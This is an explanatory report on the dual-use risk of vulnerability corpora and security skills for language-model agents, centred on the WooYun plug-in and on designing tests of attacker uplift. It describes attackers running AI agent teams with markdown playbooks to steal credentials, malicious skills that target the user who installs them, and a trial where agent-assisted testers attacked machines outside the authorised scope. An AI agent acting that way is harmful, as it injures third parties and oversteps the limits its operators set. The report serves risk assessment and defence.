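# Dual-use risk of vulnerability collections and security skills for language models

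## How vulnerability data and skills enter a language model's work

Language models can read a program's source code and find security flaws in it. People who use them for this often first give the model extra material, such as a collection of previously found flaws or written instructions for carrying out an audit. Most of those who publish such material mean it for defenders, but attackers can download it too, which makes it dual-use. Some attackers have experimented with a plug-in built on old bug reports from the Chinese site WooYun, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). How much the material helps an attacker depends on what the model could do without it and on how the text reaches the model.

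### Flaws, records and fixes

The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its *Terminology* as a flaw in software or hardware that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can read what they should not see, alter what they should not touch, or stop the system from working.

*CWE-639*, an entry in the public list of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives the example of a web application that shows logged-in customers a list of their own invoices. When a customer picks one, the browser sends the invoice number to the server, which looks it up in the database and returns the invoice. The developer wrote the database query to prevent SQL injection, an attack in which someone sends database commands along with the number, but the code never checks whose invoice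 it is. A customer can therefore get someone else's invoice by sending its number. The developer can fix this by making the server check that the logged-in customer has permission to see the invoice before returning it.

Flaws of this kind look trivial but can do great damage. One contributed to the 2019 exposure of more than 800 million personal financial files from an American company, according to a 2023 advisory from Australia's cyber security agency, ACSC, and two American agencies. The agencies say the mistake recurs because every application has its own rules about who may see what, so no ready-made library can supply the missing check.

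The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers kinds of mistake, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers individual flaws in particular products. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a flaw receives a CVE number once it is publicly known. For example, CWE-639 is the mistake of fetching a record by a key that the user controls, without checking permission, and CVE-2022-0732 is one instance of it, in the servers behind a group of phone-spying apps. The database behind GCVE's *CWE-639* links 5,432 vulnerabilities to this weakness. A vulnerability corpus, meaning an organised collection of records of past flaws, can therefore hold thousands of examples of nearly the same mistake.

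An advisory is a structured public notice about one flaw. In GitHub's advisory database, it may list the affected packages and versions, a severity rating, the CWE number and links to the patch, which is the code change that removes the flaw. A flaw is a zero-day while the maintainer does not know about it, and a one-day after someone has disclosed it but before every user has patched it. Between these stages, the finder usually follows coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details after a fix or a deadline.

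An exploit is a tool, usually software, that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. A proof of concept only demonstrates that the flaw is real. In the invoice example, it could be a short script that logs in as one test customer and fetches another's invoice. CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of flaws, distinguishes the two. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*, version 4 classes a flaw as "unreported" if nobody knows of any exploit code, "PoC" if a proof of concept exists but has not led to a reliable exploit in real attacks, and "attacked" if someone has observed attackers exploiting it.

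Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks. In the invoice example, exploiting the flaw takes hardly any extra work, because whoever notices the missing check can send another number. When a program mishandles memory, crashing it may be easy, but turning the crash into control of the machine may take much more effort. It therefore helps to score the two tasks separately when testing models. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) did so in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, using 371 open-source flaws that they had held back for testing. Codex Security, a commercial scanner from OpenAI, matched the known flaw in 9.2 percent of the cases but produced a working exploit for only 13 of the 371, or 3.5 percent.

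Even a finished exploit may fail in use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a criminal group that used AI to build a working zero-day exploit for a popular administration tool. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but implementation errors probably interfered with that plan. Material that helps with one step, such as building an exploit, may do little to help with the next, such as using it.

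### Weights, harness and supplied material

Suppose that the firm behind the invoice application asks a model to audit it. The result depends partly on the model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold everything it has learned. They already contain a great deal about security. A model trained on the public web will hardly need a corpus to learn that a missing ownership check is a flaw. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a stronger and rather exuberant claim from an essay on exploit research, that a frontier model "already encodes supernatural amounts of correlation across vast bodies of source code". But the weights lack whatever appeared after training ended. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for supplying vulnerability records from outside, since the model may otherwise lack information about newly disclosed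 flaws and new patterns of attack.

The harness is the software around the model. It opens the files of the invoice application, runs commands, keeps track of a long job and provides an isolated place to run the program. This lets the model create two test customers and check whether the first can read the second's invoices, whereas without a harness it could only comment on code that someone pastes in. A model working in a harness is called an agent. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode are two widely used harnesses.

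Supplied material is any text or script that the model receives from outside its weights. For the invoice audit, it might be a single page telling the model to list every place where the application fetches a record by number, look for the ownership check in each, and report a flaw only after one test customer has read another's invoice. Such a written procedure is called a playbook. Wang and colleagues divide a playbook into workflow, knowledge and validation. On this page, the list of places to visit is workflow, the idea that a missing ownership check matters is knowledge, and the requirement for a successful test is validation.

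They also write the audit as a function,

run(G, P, case) → (trace, artifacts, evidence),

where G is the model together with its harness, P is the playbook, and the case is a copy of the target software with an environment to run it in. The outputs are a log of what the agent did, the findings it reports, and the evidence from running the program. The notation is useful because it shows what one has to hold still. If G stays the same and P changes from an empty playbook to a full one, then a rise in the number of flaws found is due to the playbook, give or take chance. If a team buys a stronger model and installs a playbook in the same week, nobody can tell which of them did the work.

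Material about the target's own flaw differs from the other material supplied to a model. An advisory for the invoice application reveals the flaw in that application, while a corpus of flaws in other products at most hints at where to look. Wang and colleagues forbade their agents to look up the target's own advisory, its patch, public proofs of concept or discussions of the flaw, and checked the logs to make sure they had not.

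### Priming, retrieval and fine-tuning

The simplest way to give a model a corpus is to put it, or a digest of it, in the context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next words. This is called priming. For example, the auditor pastes in twenty old cases of missing ownership checks, then the invoice application's code, then a request to find flaws. Priming doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the session.

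Priming can work even if the model already knows every case in it. A model may understand CWE-639 and still spend an audit looking for SQL injection because the code contains a database query. Twenty cases about ownership make the model more likely to look at ownership. But a context has a limited size and each word in it costs money, so nobody would paste in all 5,432 records. Someone has to condense them first, and the digest may keep the lesson but lose the detail that made a particular case useful.

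Retrieval avoids the digest by picking out a few records for each piece of code. Kaniewski and colleagues took apart six open-source systems that do this, and the systems differ at almost every step. With the invoice lookup as the code under audit, the process runs like this:

1. *Form a query.* Three of the six systems search with the code itself. Others have a model describe what the code does and search with the description, and one has the model guess at up to two possible flaws and searches with the guesses. The choice matters. The invoice code looks like any other code that queries a database, so a search on the raw code could well bring back cases of SQL injection, which the developer has already prevented. A description such as "returns an invoice to a logged-in customer by number" is closer to the cases about ownership.
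2. *Search.* In dense retrieval, a small model turns the query and every record into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then measures how closely two vectors point the same way, often by cosine similarity: cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), where q is the query and d is the record. Sparse retrieval matches words instead. Hybrid retrieval combines the two.
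3. *Rank.* The search yields candidates, and some systems sort them again. One compares the wording and the grammatical structure of the code and keeps a single best example. Another runs three searches and merges the lists, so that a record near the top of several lists comes out ahead.
4. *Insert.* The system puts the chosen records into the context next to the code. They may be labelled examples of vulnerable code, or they may be written explanations of what caused an earlier flaw and how the developers fixed it.
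5. *Judge.* The model decides whether the code is vulnerable. In one of the systems it goes through the records one at a time, checking whether the code shows the cause of the old flaw and lacks the old fix.

From step 4 on, retrieval is priming with better-chosen text, and the last step still depends on the model. Kaniewski and colleagues show this with pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its patched version, and give credit only if the model flags the first and clears the second. Tossing a coin for each function would score 0.25. When the researchers supplied idealised ("oracle") knowledge, which made retrieval nearly perfect, the score still reached only 0.51. This is probably because the two functions in a pair are almost identical text, like the invoice lookup with and without its ownership check. A search will tend to return the same records for both, so the model has to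 spot the difference itself. The test used open-weight models to label functions, though, and an agent that can run the application could also check by trying a second account.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples from the corpus, such as several thousand record lookups with and without an ownership check, each correctly labeled. Afterwards the model is more likely to detect a missing check, even without a case from the corpus in its context. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or a provider that offers training as a service, whereas anyone who can type into a chat window can prime a model.

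Fine-tuning is also harder to update and undo than retrieval. Kaniewski and colleagues point out that the owner of a retrieval system can add new records without touching the model, while further training is costly. Deleting the corpus removes it from a retrieval system, but a fine-tuned model keeps what it has learned from the corpus, and so does any copy of its weights. One of the six systems can combine the two methods in a single run, retrieving the examples nearest to the code under audit and using them to adjust the model's parameters.

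### How a skill loads

A skill is a folder of instructions, with optional reference files and scripts, that an agent loads when it is relevant to a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed the format and later released it as an open standard, so the same folder now works with many agents. The folder must contain a file named SKILL.md, which opens with the skill's name and a short description.

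Agent Skills, the standard's own site, describes three stages of loading a skill: discovery, activation and execution. For example, an agent might have a skill for reviewing access checks in web applications. When the agent starts, only the skill's name and description go into its context. The description is one or two sentences explaining that the skill helps review whether users can reach each other's data. When the firm asks for its audit, the agent matches the request to the description and reads the rest of SKILL.md, which contains the audit procedure. The procedure mentions a file of past cases from billing software, and the agent opens it because the target sends invoices, but it does not open the file on medical records.

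An agent can also run a script from the folder without reading the script into its context, as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes. For example, a script could list every record lookup in the invoice application, and the model would see only the list.

Anthropic describes the amount of material that a skill can bundle as effectively unbounded, because unread files take up no context. A skill can therefore include a large corpus. The instructions in SKILL.md prime the model, and the agent searches the reference files much as a retrieval system would, except that it chooses search terms as it goes and can search again if the first results don't help. An installed skill may also have no effect, because the agent may never read past the description if it doesn't match the request. Anyone who wants to know what a skill contributes has to check the log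 to see which files the agent opened.

Skills often come bundled with other components in an installable package called a plug-in. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plug-in can hold several skills, definitions of helper agents, commands that run automatically at set moments (after every edit, for example) and connections to outside tools. The names and descriptions of its skills are in the context on every turn, whether or not the user needs them. Anthropic warns that anything a plug-in runs has the user's privileges.

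The tool connections usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to data sources, which Anthropic introduced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A tool connection gives an agent a tool, such as a code scanner, or a source of data, such as a live database of advisories, while a skill tells the agent how to go about the work. The security company Outflank, which helped build SpecterOps's public collection of skills for offensive security work, admits in *Red Team AI Skills* that the terms confused its author at first because their functions overlap. The contents matter more than the label for judging risk, because a "security plug-in" may be a page of advice or an archive of old cases with working scripts and a connection to a scanner.

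A skill can also contain instructions meant to harm the person who installs it, for example by stealing their data. This is a separate problem from the help that a legitimate skill may give an attacker.

### The same question from both sides

An auditor and a thief who open the invoice application both want to know whether one customer can read another's invoices. Public guidance on this flaw describes almost the same search for both. MITRE explains that an attacker would look wherever the application retrieves a user's data by a key that the user can change. ACSC and its partners advise defenders to have testers map every place where user input refers directly to a record, then try those places with accounts of different privilege levels. A skill that makes an agent better at this search will therefore help whoever runs the agent.

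The auditor has the owner's permission and uses the answer to write a report or a patch, while the thief has no permission and goes on to collect invoices. Firms also hire penetration testers to attack their systems and exploit flaws, so the distinction between finding and exploiting a flaw does not separate legitimate users from attackers. OpenAI's access rules for security work allow for this. Its standard tier for trusted defenders covers reviewing code, sorting reported flaws and checking patches, and it has a more specialised model for authorised testers who must confirm in a controlled environment that a flaw is exploitable.

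A model has little evidence for telling defensive use from offensive use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The same request could lead to a patch or a break-in. The source code doesn't reveal the user's purpose either, since an attacker can download an open-source billing program as easily as the firm that runs it. The people who publish a corpus or a skill therefore have to estimate its uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with it than with the best available alternative, and weigh that against its benefit to defenders.

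## Finding out what a corpus adds: the WooYun plug-in

Before estimating uplift, an assessor has to find out what the material contains, who has used it and what changes when a model has it. The WooYun plug-in is a good first case because its makers list its contents and have published a test of what it adds. There is much less evidence about attackers, and most of it comes from one paragraph from Google.

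### WooYun and its records

WooYun was a Chinese website where volunteer hackers reported flaws in other people's systems. Fang Xiaodun, a former head of security at the search company Baidu, founded it in 2010, and by 2016 it had about 5,000 members. Companies that registered signed an agreement authorising members to test their systems, and some offered cash prizes (Lin and McFarland, 2016, *Are China's 'Ethical Hackers' Cyber Heroes or Criminals?*). Members published proofs of concept for the flaws they found (Davidson, 2016, *Dark Times Ahead for Chinese White Hats*). A WooYun record can therefore give much more detail than an entry in a list of weaknesses, including how a flaw worked on a named company's site.

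The members' legal position was uncertain. In December 2015 one of them, Yuan Wei, reported a flaw in the dating site Jiayuan, which fixed it and thanked him. A month later Jiayuan's parent company told the police that someone had begun stealing account data on the day of Yuan's test, and in March 2016 the police arrested him. The server logs for that day contained more than 4,400 requests from 11 addresses, but seven months after the arrest Lin and McFarland wrote that the courts were still trying to work out whether Jiayuan had mistaken a test for an attack or both had happened on the same day.

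In July 2016 the authorities detained about ten leading members of WooYun, including Fang. The site went offline on July 19, and a notice the next day said it would soon return after an upgrade, but it never did. A source cited by Hong Kong Free Press (2016) said that members had shut the site themselves to reduce their risk. The reasons for the arrests remained unclear, though WooYun told journalists that the investigation had nothing to do with Yuan.

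WooYun's records remained available after the site closed. Academics had collected them while it was running, and *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (2015) drew on public data from WooYun and the American platform HackerOne. Programmers also wrote tools to crawl and search the reports, and GitHub still hosts a copy of one of these tools. A repository called "wooyun_all_bugs" appeared in May 2017, according to ecosyste.ms' *wooyun_all_bugs*, and users forked it 166 times. It was under 5 kilobytes, too small to hold the reports, so it presumably pointed to copies elsewhere.

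This history matters for uplift because an attacker without the plug-in could still have obtained old WooYun reports and searched them, or pasted some into a model. The plug-in's contribution is sorting and condensing the records and putting them in a form that an agent loads automatically.

### From archive to plug-in

By late January 2026 a Chinese group called Tanwei Security Lab had turned the records into a skill for Claude Code. The group publishes the skill on GitHub under the name tanweai, where it had 1,643 stars (a kind of public bookmark) after about three months, according to SourcePulse's *wooyun-legacy*. The American security company Trail of Bits added its own version to a collection of plug-ins that its staff have reviewed. That version includes an instruction to test only systems for which the user has written authorisation, but an attacker can ignore or delete it.

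The current plug-in has 29 knowledge files in three layers, and the agent goes deeper only when a task calls for it. As tanweai's *WooYun Legacy* describes them, the layers are:

- **Domain references (6 files).** These load first. They contain testing methods, checklists and common patterns of attack for areas such as authentication, authorisation and payments.
- **Analysis manuals (8 files).** These explain the root causes of particular types of flaw. They also contain sample attack inputs and ways round the filters that protect websites.
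- **The case database (15 files).** The agent opens these when it wants to cite a case or look up an example. They contain case titles, figures on how often each pattern occurred, and fragments of the inputs people used.

The plug-in can be installed in two versions. The recommended version is 432 kilobytes and includes the first two layers in full, but it reduces the case database to 60 kilobytes of indexes. The full version has 71 megabytes of raw case records, over a thousand times the size of those indexes, plus written procedures for testing telecoms companies and banks. The recommended version mostly gives an agent a digest, while the full version also lets the agent search the original cases, which makes the plug-in closer to a retrieval system. Findings about one version may not hold for the other, so assessors should record which one they assessed.

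Automated safety ratings do little to sort this out. On the same day in February 2026, Snyk's *wooyun-legacy* (2026) rated a skill of that name a critical risk, but Gen Agent Trust Hub's *wooyun-legacy* (2026) rated it safe.

### Why the case counts differ

Descriptions of the project give the number of cases as 88,636, "over 85,000" or 22,132. The first figure is for the original skill, which covered web flaws of every type. The last is for a newer plug-in about business-logic flaws, which are flaws in the rules that an application enforces. In one of its cases, somebody bought a film site's ¥2,588 subscription for ¥0.50. Vibe Index's *vuln-analysis-expert* lists the older skill and the newer plug-in in the same repository, each with its own count.

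The change in scope is large enough to explain the gap. Trail of Bits' *Skills-curated wooyun-legacy*, which keeps the older total of 88,636, lists 27,732 cases of SQL injection alone, more than all the cases in the newer plug-in. Google's "over 85,000" looks like a rounded count of the older collection.

Some smaller discrepancies remain. The newer plug-in sorts its cases into six domains whose counts add up to 28,524, or 6,392 more than the stated total, so some cases presumably appear in more than one domain. For the older collection, SourcePulse puts command execution, in which an attacker gets a server to run commands, at 19 percent of the 88,636 cases, while Trail of Bits counts 6,826, which is under 8 percent. Trail of Bits treats some kinds of remote code execution separately, which may explain part of the difference. Statistics from the corpus therefore depend heavily on how someone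 sorted the cases.

Google's figure suggests that the attackers it observed had the older, broader collection. If so, tanweai's published test, which used the newer plug-in, did not cover the material those attackers had.

### What Google saw attackers do

In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had observed threat actors "experiment with" wooyun-legacy. The passage doesn't identify them, but it appears in a section on state-sponsored groups that mostly discusses actors linked to China and North Korea. Google calls this a more sophisticated use of AI than telling a model to act as a security expert, another technique the report describes.

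Google says that priming a model with the plug-in's cases steers it to approach code "like a seasoned expert" and to "identify logic flaws that the base model might otherwise fail to prioritize". This claim is about what the model attends to more than what it knows, and it is a plausible account of how priming could help. But Google gives no measurements, and its wording is close to the project's own publicity, which SourcePulse summarises as giving Claude the analytical abilities of a senior security expert. Google may simply have been describing what the plug-in was designed to do.

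In its paragraph on the plug-in, Google mentions no flaw that the attackers found with it, no exploit and no victim. Google also doesn't compare the model's performance with and without the plug-in. The report is therefore evidence of the attackers' interest in the material, but not of uplift. They may still have succeeded, since Google may have seen only part of what they did or withheld some details.

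The AI-built zero-day exploit mentioned in the previous section is in the same report, but nothing there connects it to WooYun. The exploit came from criminals, whereas the plug-in appears under state-sponsored groups. The exploit was a Python script for bypassing two-factor authentication in a web-based administration tool, and it required a valid username and password. Google inferred that a model had helped from the script's textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and invented severity score.

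The confusion is easy to make because the exploit also relied on a logic flaw. The developer had written an exception into the code, assuming that certain requests could be trusted. The plug-in is meant to point models to roughly this type of mistake. But Google attributes the discovery to frontier models' general ability to infer a developer's intent and notice code that contradicts it. If that is right, the case slightly weakens the argument that attackers need a corpus to find logic flaws.

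Google Threat Intelligence Group also described the North Korean group APT45 sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check proofs of concept. Google says this gave the group a larger stock of usable exploits than it could practically manage without AI. But APT45 was using information specific to its targets, so its results are weak evidence of what a collection of old flaws in other products would add.

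### Later reports of attackers using written instructions

A stronger case for the value of supplied material came in September 2026, though the material was playbooks, not a vulnerability corpus. A financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents there, giving them a simple prompt and instructions prepared in advance as markdown files, the plain-text format that skills use. In less than six hours, the operation planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from third parties, according to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity’*, an account of Google's findings.

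The instructions let the agents run the scanning, fix problems and rotate their network addresses without the attacker stepping in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) likewise describes the playbooks as driving the scanning and the theft. The attacker used something very like a skill, and the attack succeeded.

It is still hard to tell how much the playbooks contributed to the campaign's success. The attacker also had a capable coding model, a harness for several agents and a victim's cloud account, which let the traffic come from legitimate addresses. Nobody ran the campaign again without the playbooks. They might have saved a skilled attacker only the hour it would take to type much the same instructions into the chat. An unskilled attacker who got them from someone else might not have had a working campaign without them. It is unclear from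 the press accounts who wrote the playbooks.

Other reports from 2026 are mostly about the harness. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected China-linked actor using two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders advice on intrusions that use ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks. Such frameworks may include written instructions, so an assessor should check the package's contents before crediting the software alone. As of early December 2026, no public report seems to trace a break-in to the WooYun plug-in or any other vulnerability corpus.

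### The project's own test

The best source of evidence on what the plug-in changes is tanweai's own evaluation. Claude did twelve tasks covering all six domains, each with and without the plug-in. The project checked the answers against 72 assertions, or statements that a good answer should satisfy. Claude passed all 72 with the plug-in and 47 without it. The site lists the second result as 64.6 percent, but 47/72 is 65.3 percent. The site's figure may be a mistake, or it may be the average of the twelve tasks' pass rates, which could differ from the overall rate if some tasks had more assertions than others.

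A gain of almost 35 percentage points would be impressive if it were a gain in security work. Most of it is not:

| What the assertions checked | With plug-in | Without plug-in | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to WooYun cases | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 |
| WooYun statistics | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 |
| Security content of the answer | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 1 |
| Total | 72 of 72 | 47 of 72 | 25 |

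Of the 25 extra passes, 24 came from assertions that required WooYun cases or statistics. A model with the WooYun files will obviously do better at quoting them. Such quotations may help a consultant convince a client's managers that a payment flaw is serious, and tanweai sells the plug-in largely on that basis. They are less useful to a thief, who doesn't have to convince anyone that the flaw is serious.

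The 24 items do at least show that the material reached Claude's answers in all twelve tasks, so the small difference in security content can't be explained by the skill failing to load.

That difference is one assertion out of 48, or 2.1 percentage points. It is not evidence of a real effect, because models' answers vary between runs, and if chance had flipped one assertion, it would have favoured the plug-in half the time. tanweai draws much the same conclusion, writing that Claude already knows the testing methods and that the plug-in teaches no new ones. Because the makers were grading their own product, their statement that it adds little skill is more believable than a claim that it adds a lot. However, people who publish attack techniques also have a reason to say that the techniques are not new.

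The plug-in may still give attackers uplift that this test could not detect. Claude passed 47 of the 48 security assertions without help, so the largest gain the test could register was one more pass. Even if the plug-in doubled the number of difficult flaws that an agent found in real applications, the score could have been the same, because the questions were too easy for Claude. A weaker model would have had more room to improve.

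The test also measured only written answers. Claude didn't attack anything, so an answer could pass by giving a sensible plan for testing a shop's payment system, even if following it wouldn't uncover a flaw. The published results don't cover false alarms, working exploits, or the time and money spent per flaw. Uplift includes reducing the time and money needed to succeed, which a plug-in could do without improving any single answer.

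One way it might do so is by changing what an agent tries first. Google had this effect in mind, and tanweai also advertises it, for a tester who has two days to examine a large platform and can't check everything. The plug-in ranks types of flaw by the share of their WooYun cases that were high-severity. That share is 88 percent for password resets and 68.7 percent for payment bypasses.

It isn't clear that this ranking would help an attacker much. The percentages estimate

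P(high severity | a WooYun member reported a flaw of this type),

but someone deciding where to look needs something closer to

P(finding a serious flaw of this type in this target | an hour spent looking).

The two can differ a lot. WooYun's reports record the flaws that members found, but not the hours they spent searching without success. The reports also date from 2010 to 2016. The project argues that tampering with a price works the same way in 2026 as it did in 2012, which is reasonable, but it concedes that the plug-in has limited coverage of newer technology such as cloud-native applications. The ranking could still be better than the order a model would choose by itself. Testing this would require running agents on test applications with and without the ranking and recording how long each took to find a flaw.

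## Designing a test of attacker uplift

A test needs harder targets and working exploits to detect uplift that tanweai's evaluation could have missed. Its designers also have to decide whose success to measure and what that person would have done without the material, because the same corpus can look powerful or useless depending on the comparison.

### Defining uplift

An assessor can write the uplift from some supplied material S as

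U = P(success | a, G, S, t, b) − P(success | a, A, t, b),

where a is the actor, G is the model with its harness, t is the kind of target, b is the budget of time and money, and A is the best alternative the actor has without S. If A is simply G without S, then U is the effect of the material. If A is something else, such as a stronger model, then U can be negative even though S makes G better.

Material can also leave the success rate alone and make each success cheaper. The test should therefore report a second quantity, the cost per success:

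C = (spending on all runs, including failures) / (number of successes).

A skill that halves C lets a criminal with a fixed budget break into twice as many systems.

The definition of uplift has to include the agent's budget. Britain's AI Security Institute found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Suppose a playbook helps an agent find a flaw in twenty minutes that would otherwise take an hour. The playbook greatly raises the success rate under a thirty-minute limit, but under a two-hour limit the agent succeeds either way and the playbook only saves time. Wang and colleagues stopped each run after 20 turns or two hours, so their results may not hold for an attacker who is willing to let the agent run longer.

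### Choosing the baseline

In an invented example, novices attack 100 web applications like the invoice system. They break into 5 without AI, 40 with a model, 46 with a model and web search, and 48 with a model, web search and a corpus. The uplift with all three is 43 points over no AI, 8 points over the model alone, and 2 points over the model with web search. Only the 2 points are due to the corpus. The model accounts for 35 of the 43 points, and web search accounts for 6 of the 8.

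"No model" is the right baseline for testing whether AI helps attackers at all, but it is rarely right for testing a corpus or a skill. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 159 had used language-model tools for it in the past year. Criminals may use models less, but those who download a skill for an AI agent presumably already have an agent to run it.

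Giving the control group web search matters most when the material is already public, like the WooYun reports. Biologists have done this in trials of human uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the control group could use the internet but no language models, and the novices with models were about four times as accurate. That design measures what models add to web search. To measure what a corpus adds to models and web search, an assessor would give both groups those tools and only one group the corpus.

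The best alternative may also be a different model. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced working exploits for 4 of the 371 held-back flaws with an empty playbook and for 23 with a full one, a gain of 5.1 percentage points. But GLM-5.1, an open-source model, produced 18 with an empty playbook. An attacker who already runs GLM-5.1 would gain only 5 more exploits, or 1.3 points, by switching to GPT-5.4 and its playbook. The 5.1-point gain shows that the playbook works, but the 1.3-point gain is closer to what publishing it would mean for that attacker.

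The baseline is at least what attackers can do with downloadable-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. In 2026 AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A baseline measured last year is therefore too low.

### Novices, criminals and state teams

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the actor, the techniques and the stage of the attack. It also suggests looking for the bottlenecks where AI could help most. These depend heavily on the attacker. A novice may not know where to start, while a skilled criminal knows the method but has limited time. A state team may have its own experts, tools and archive of old flaws, so a public corpus probably adds little to what it can do, though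 it might save time.

The largest randomised trial of novices in this field comes from the research institute RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 and let half of them use AI tools. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone in any group completed the harder chains.

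The novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basics or the motivation they needed to keep going. An introductory skill could plausibly do the same, but a beginner would be unlikely to start with a database of 88,636 old cases.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. This complicates the result because an attacker with an open model would lose less time to refusals. A test of supplied material should count refusals in each arm, since a skill might change how often a model refuses as well as how well it works.

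Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect among people who already knew something about penetration testing. They matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to a coding agent, Claude Code running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network. Two experts graded the severity of each finding, from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine. The average score was 65.95 with the agent and 26.75 without, although the highest score, 158, came from a participant without it. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent did better. If the agent made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 trials.

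Two differences between the trials could explain the gap. RAND's participants used 2025 models as chatbots, while Yu and colleagues provided an agent that could run commands. RAND's main measure was whether participants completed a whole attack chain, while Yu and colleagues gave points for partial progress, which detects smaller improvements.

Evidence on who gains most is mixed. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams did better with AI and less skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). This is roughly the opposite of the pattern RAND found. The uneven group sizes suggest that teams chose whether to use AI, so the results may partly reflect differences between the teams that chose it and those that didn't.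 The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the difference RAND found between novices and technical users was also uncertain.

An attacker's gain can also differ from a legitimate tester's. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with the agent attacked machines outside the authorised scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. This is a serious failure for a hired tester, but not for an attacker, who isn't bound by an authorised scope.

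### Human-assisted and autonomous attacks

Yu and colleagues also let the same agent attack the network by itself. It scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but it never got a foothold on an internal machine. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got findings on internal machines, as did 3 of the 20 without it. The comparison is rough because the agent ran alone only once, but it shows that an attacker can earn a high points total without getting into internal machines, the most important part of the attack.

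Participants contributed largely by directing the agent, and 544 of their 1,131 interventions involved telling it what to do next. A playbook could provide some of that direction, so it probably gives more uplift to an agent working alone than to one working with an expert. Results from testing only one arrangement would therefore be misleading for the other.

Newer models need less help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up to RAND's human trial, in which four RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code with models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a person stepping in only when a process hung. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges. Using that trial's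 success rates as the baseline for a new skill would wrongly attribute several months of progress in models and harnesses to the skill.

By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy without human help. Zero Energy is a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards turned off. For models like these, testing agents alone now represents a realistic attack, as well as being a cheap substitute for testing people.

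### How laboratories define a dangerous increase

AI companies set thresholds for models, not for corpora or skills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools, it can either build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

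Neither threshold specifies how many percentage points of uplift are too many. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also gives no number, describing the risk as significantly lowering barriers to entry or increasing the impact that attackers can achieve. The frameworks do specify baselines, but different ones. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with tools such as those available in 2021. By that standard, WooYun's archive is part of the baseline because copies were online by 2017, while every modern model counts as part of the increase. This baseline is sensible for tracking the total effect of AI, but it would exaggerate the effect of one plug-in.

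Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a moving baseline for part of its decision. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk of releasing its own model low. This approach is closer to the definition of uplift above. But a series of releases could each add little to the one before and still add a great deal together. Ten skills that each raise an attacker's success rate by two points could have the same effect.

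Google also tests its models with harnesses and other additions that people are likely to use. A model's assessment should therefore include good public skills, even if their uplift is small, because they could move a model from just below a threshold to above it.

### Running the test

The test that Wang and colleagues ran is a good template, although an assessor can improve on it in a few places.

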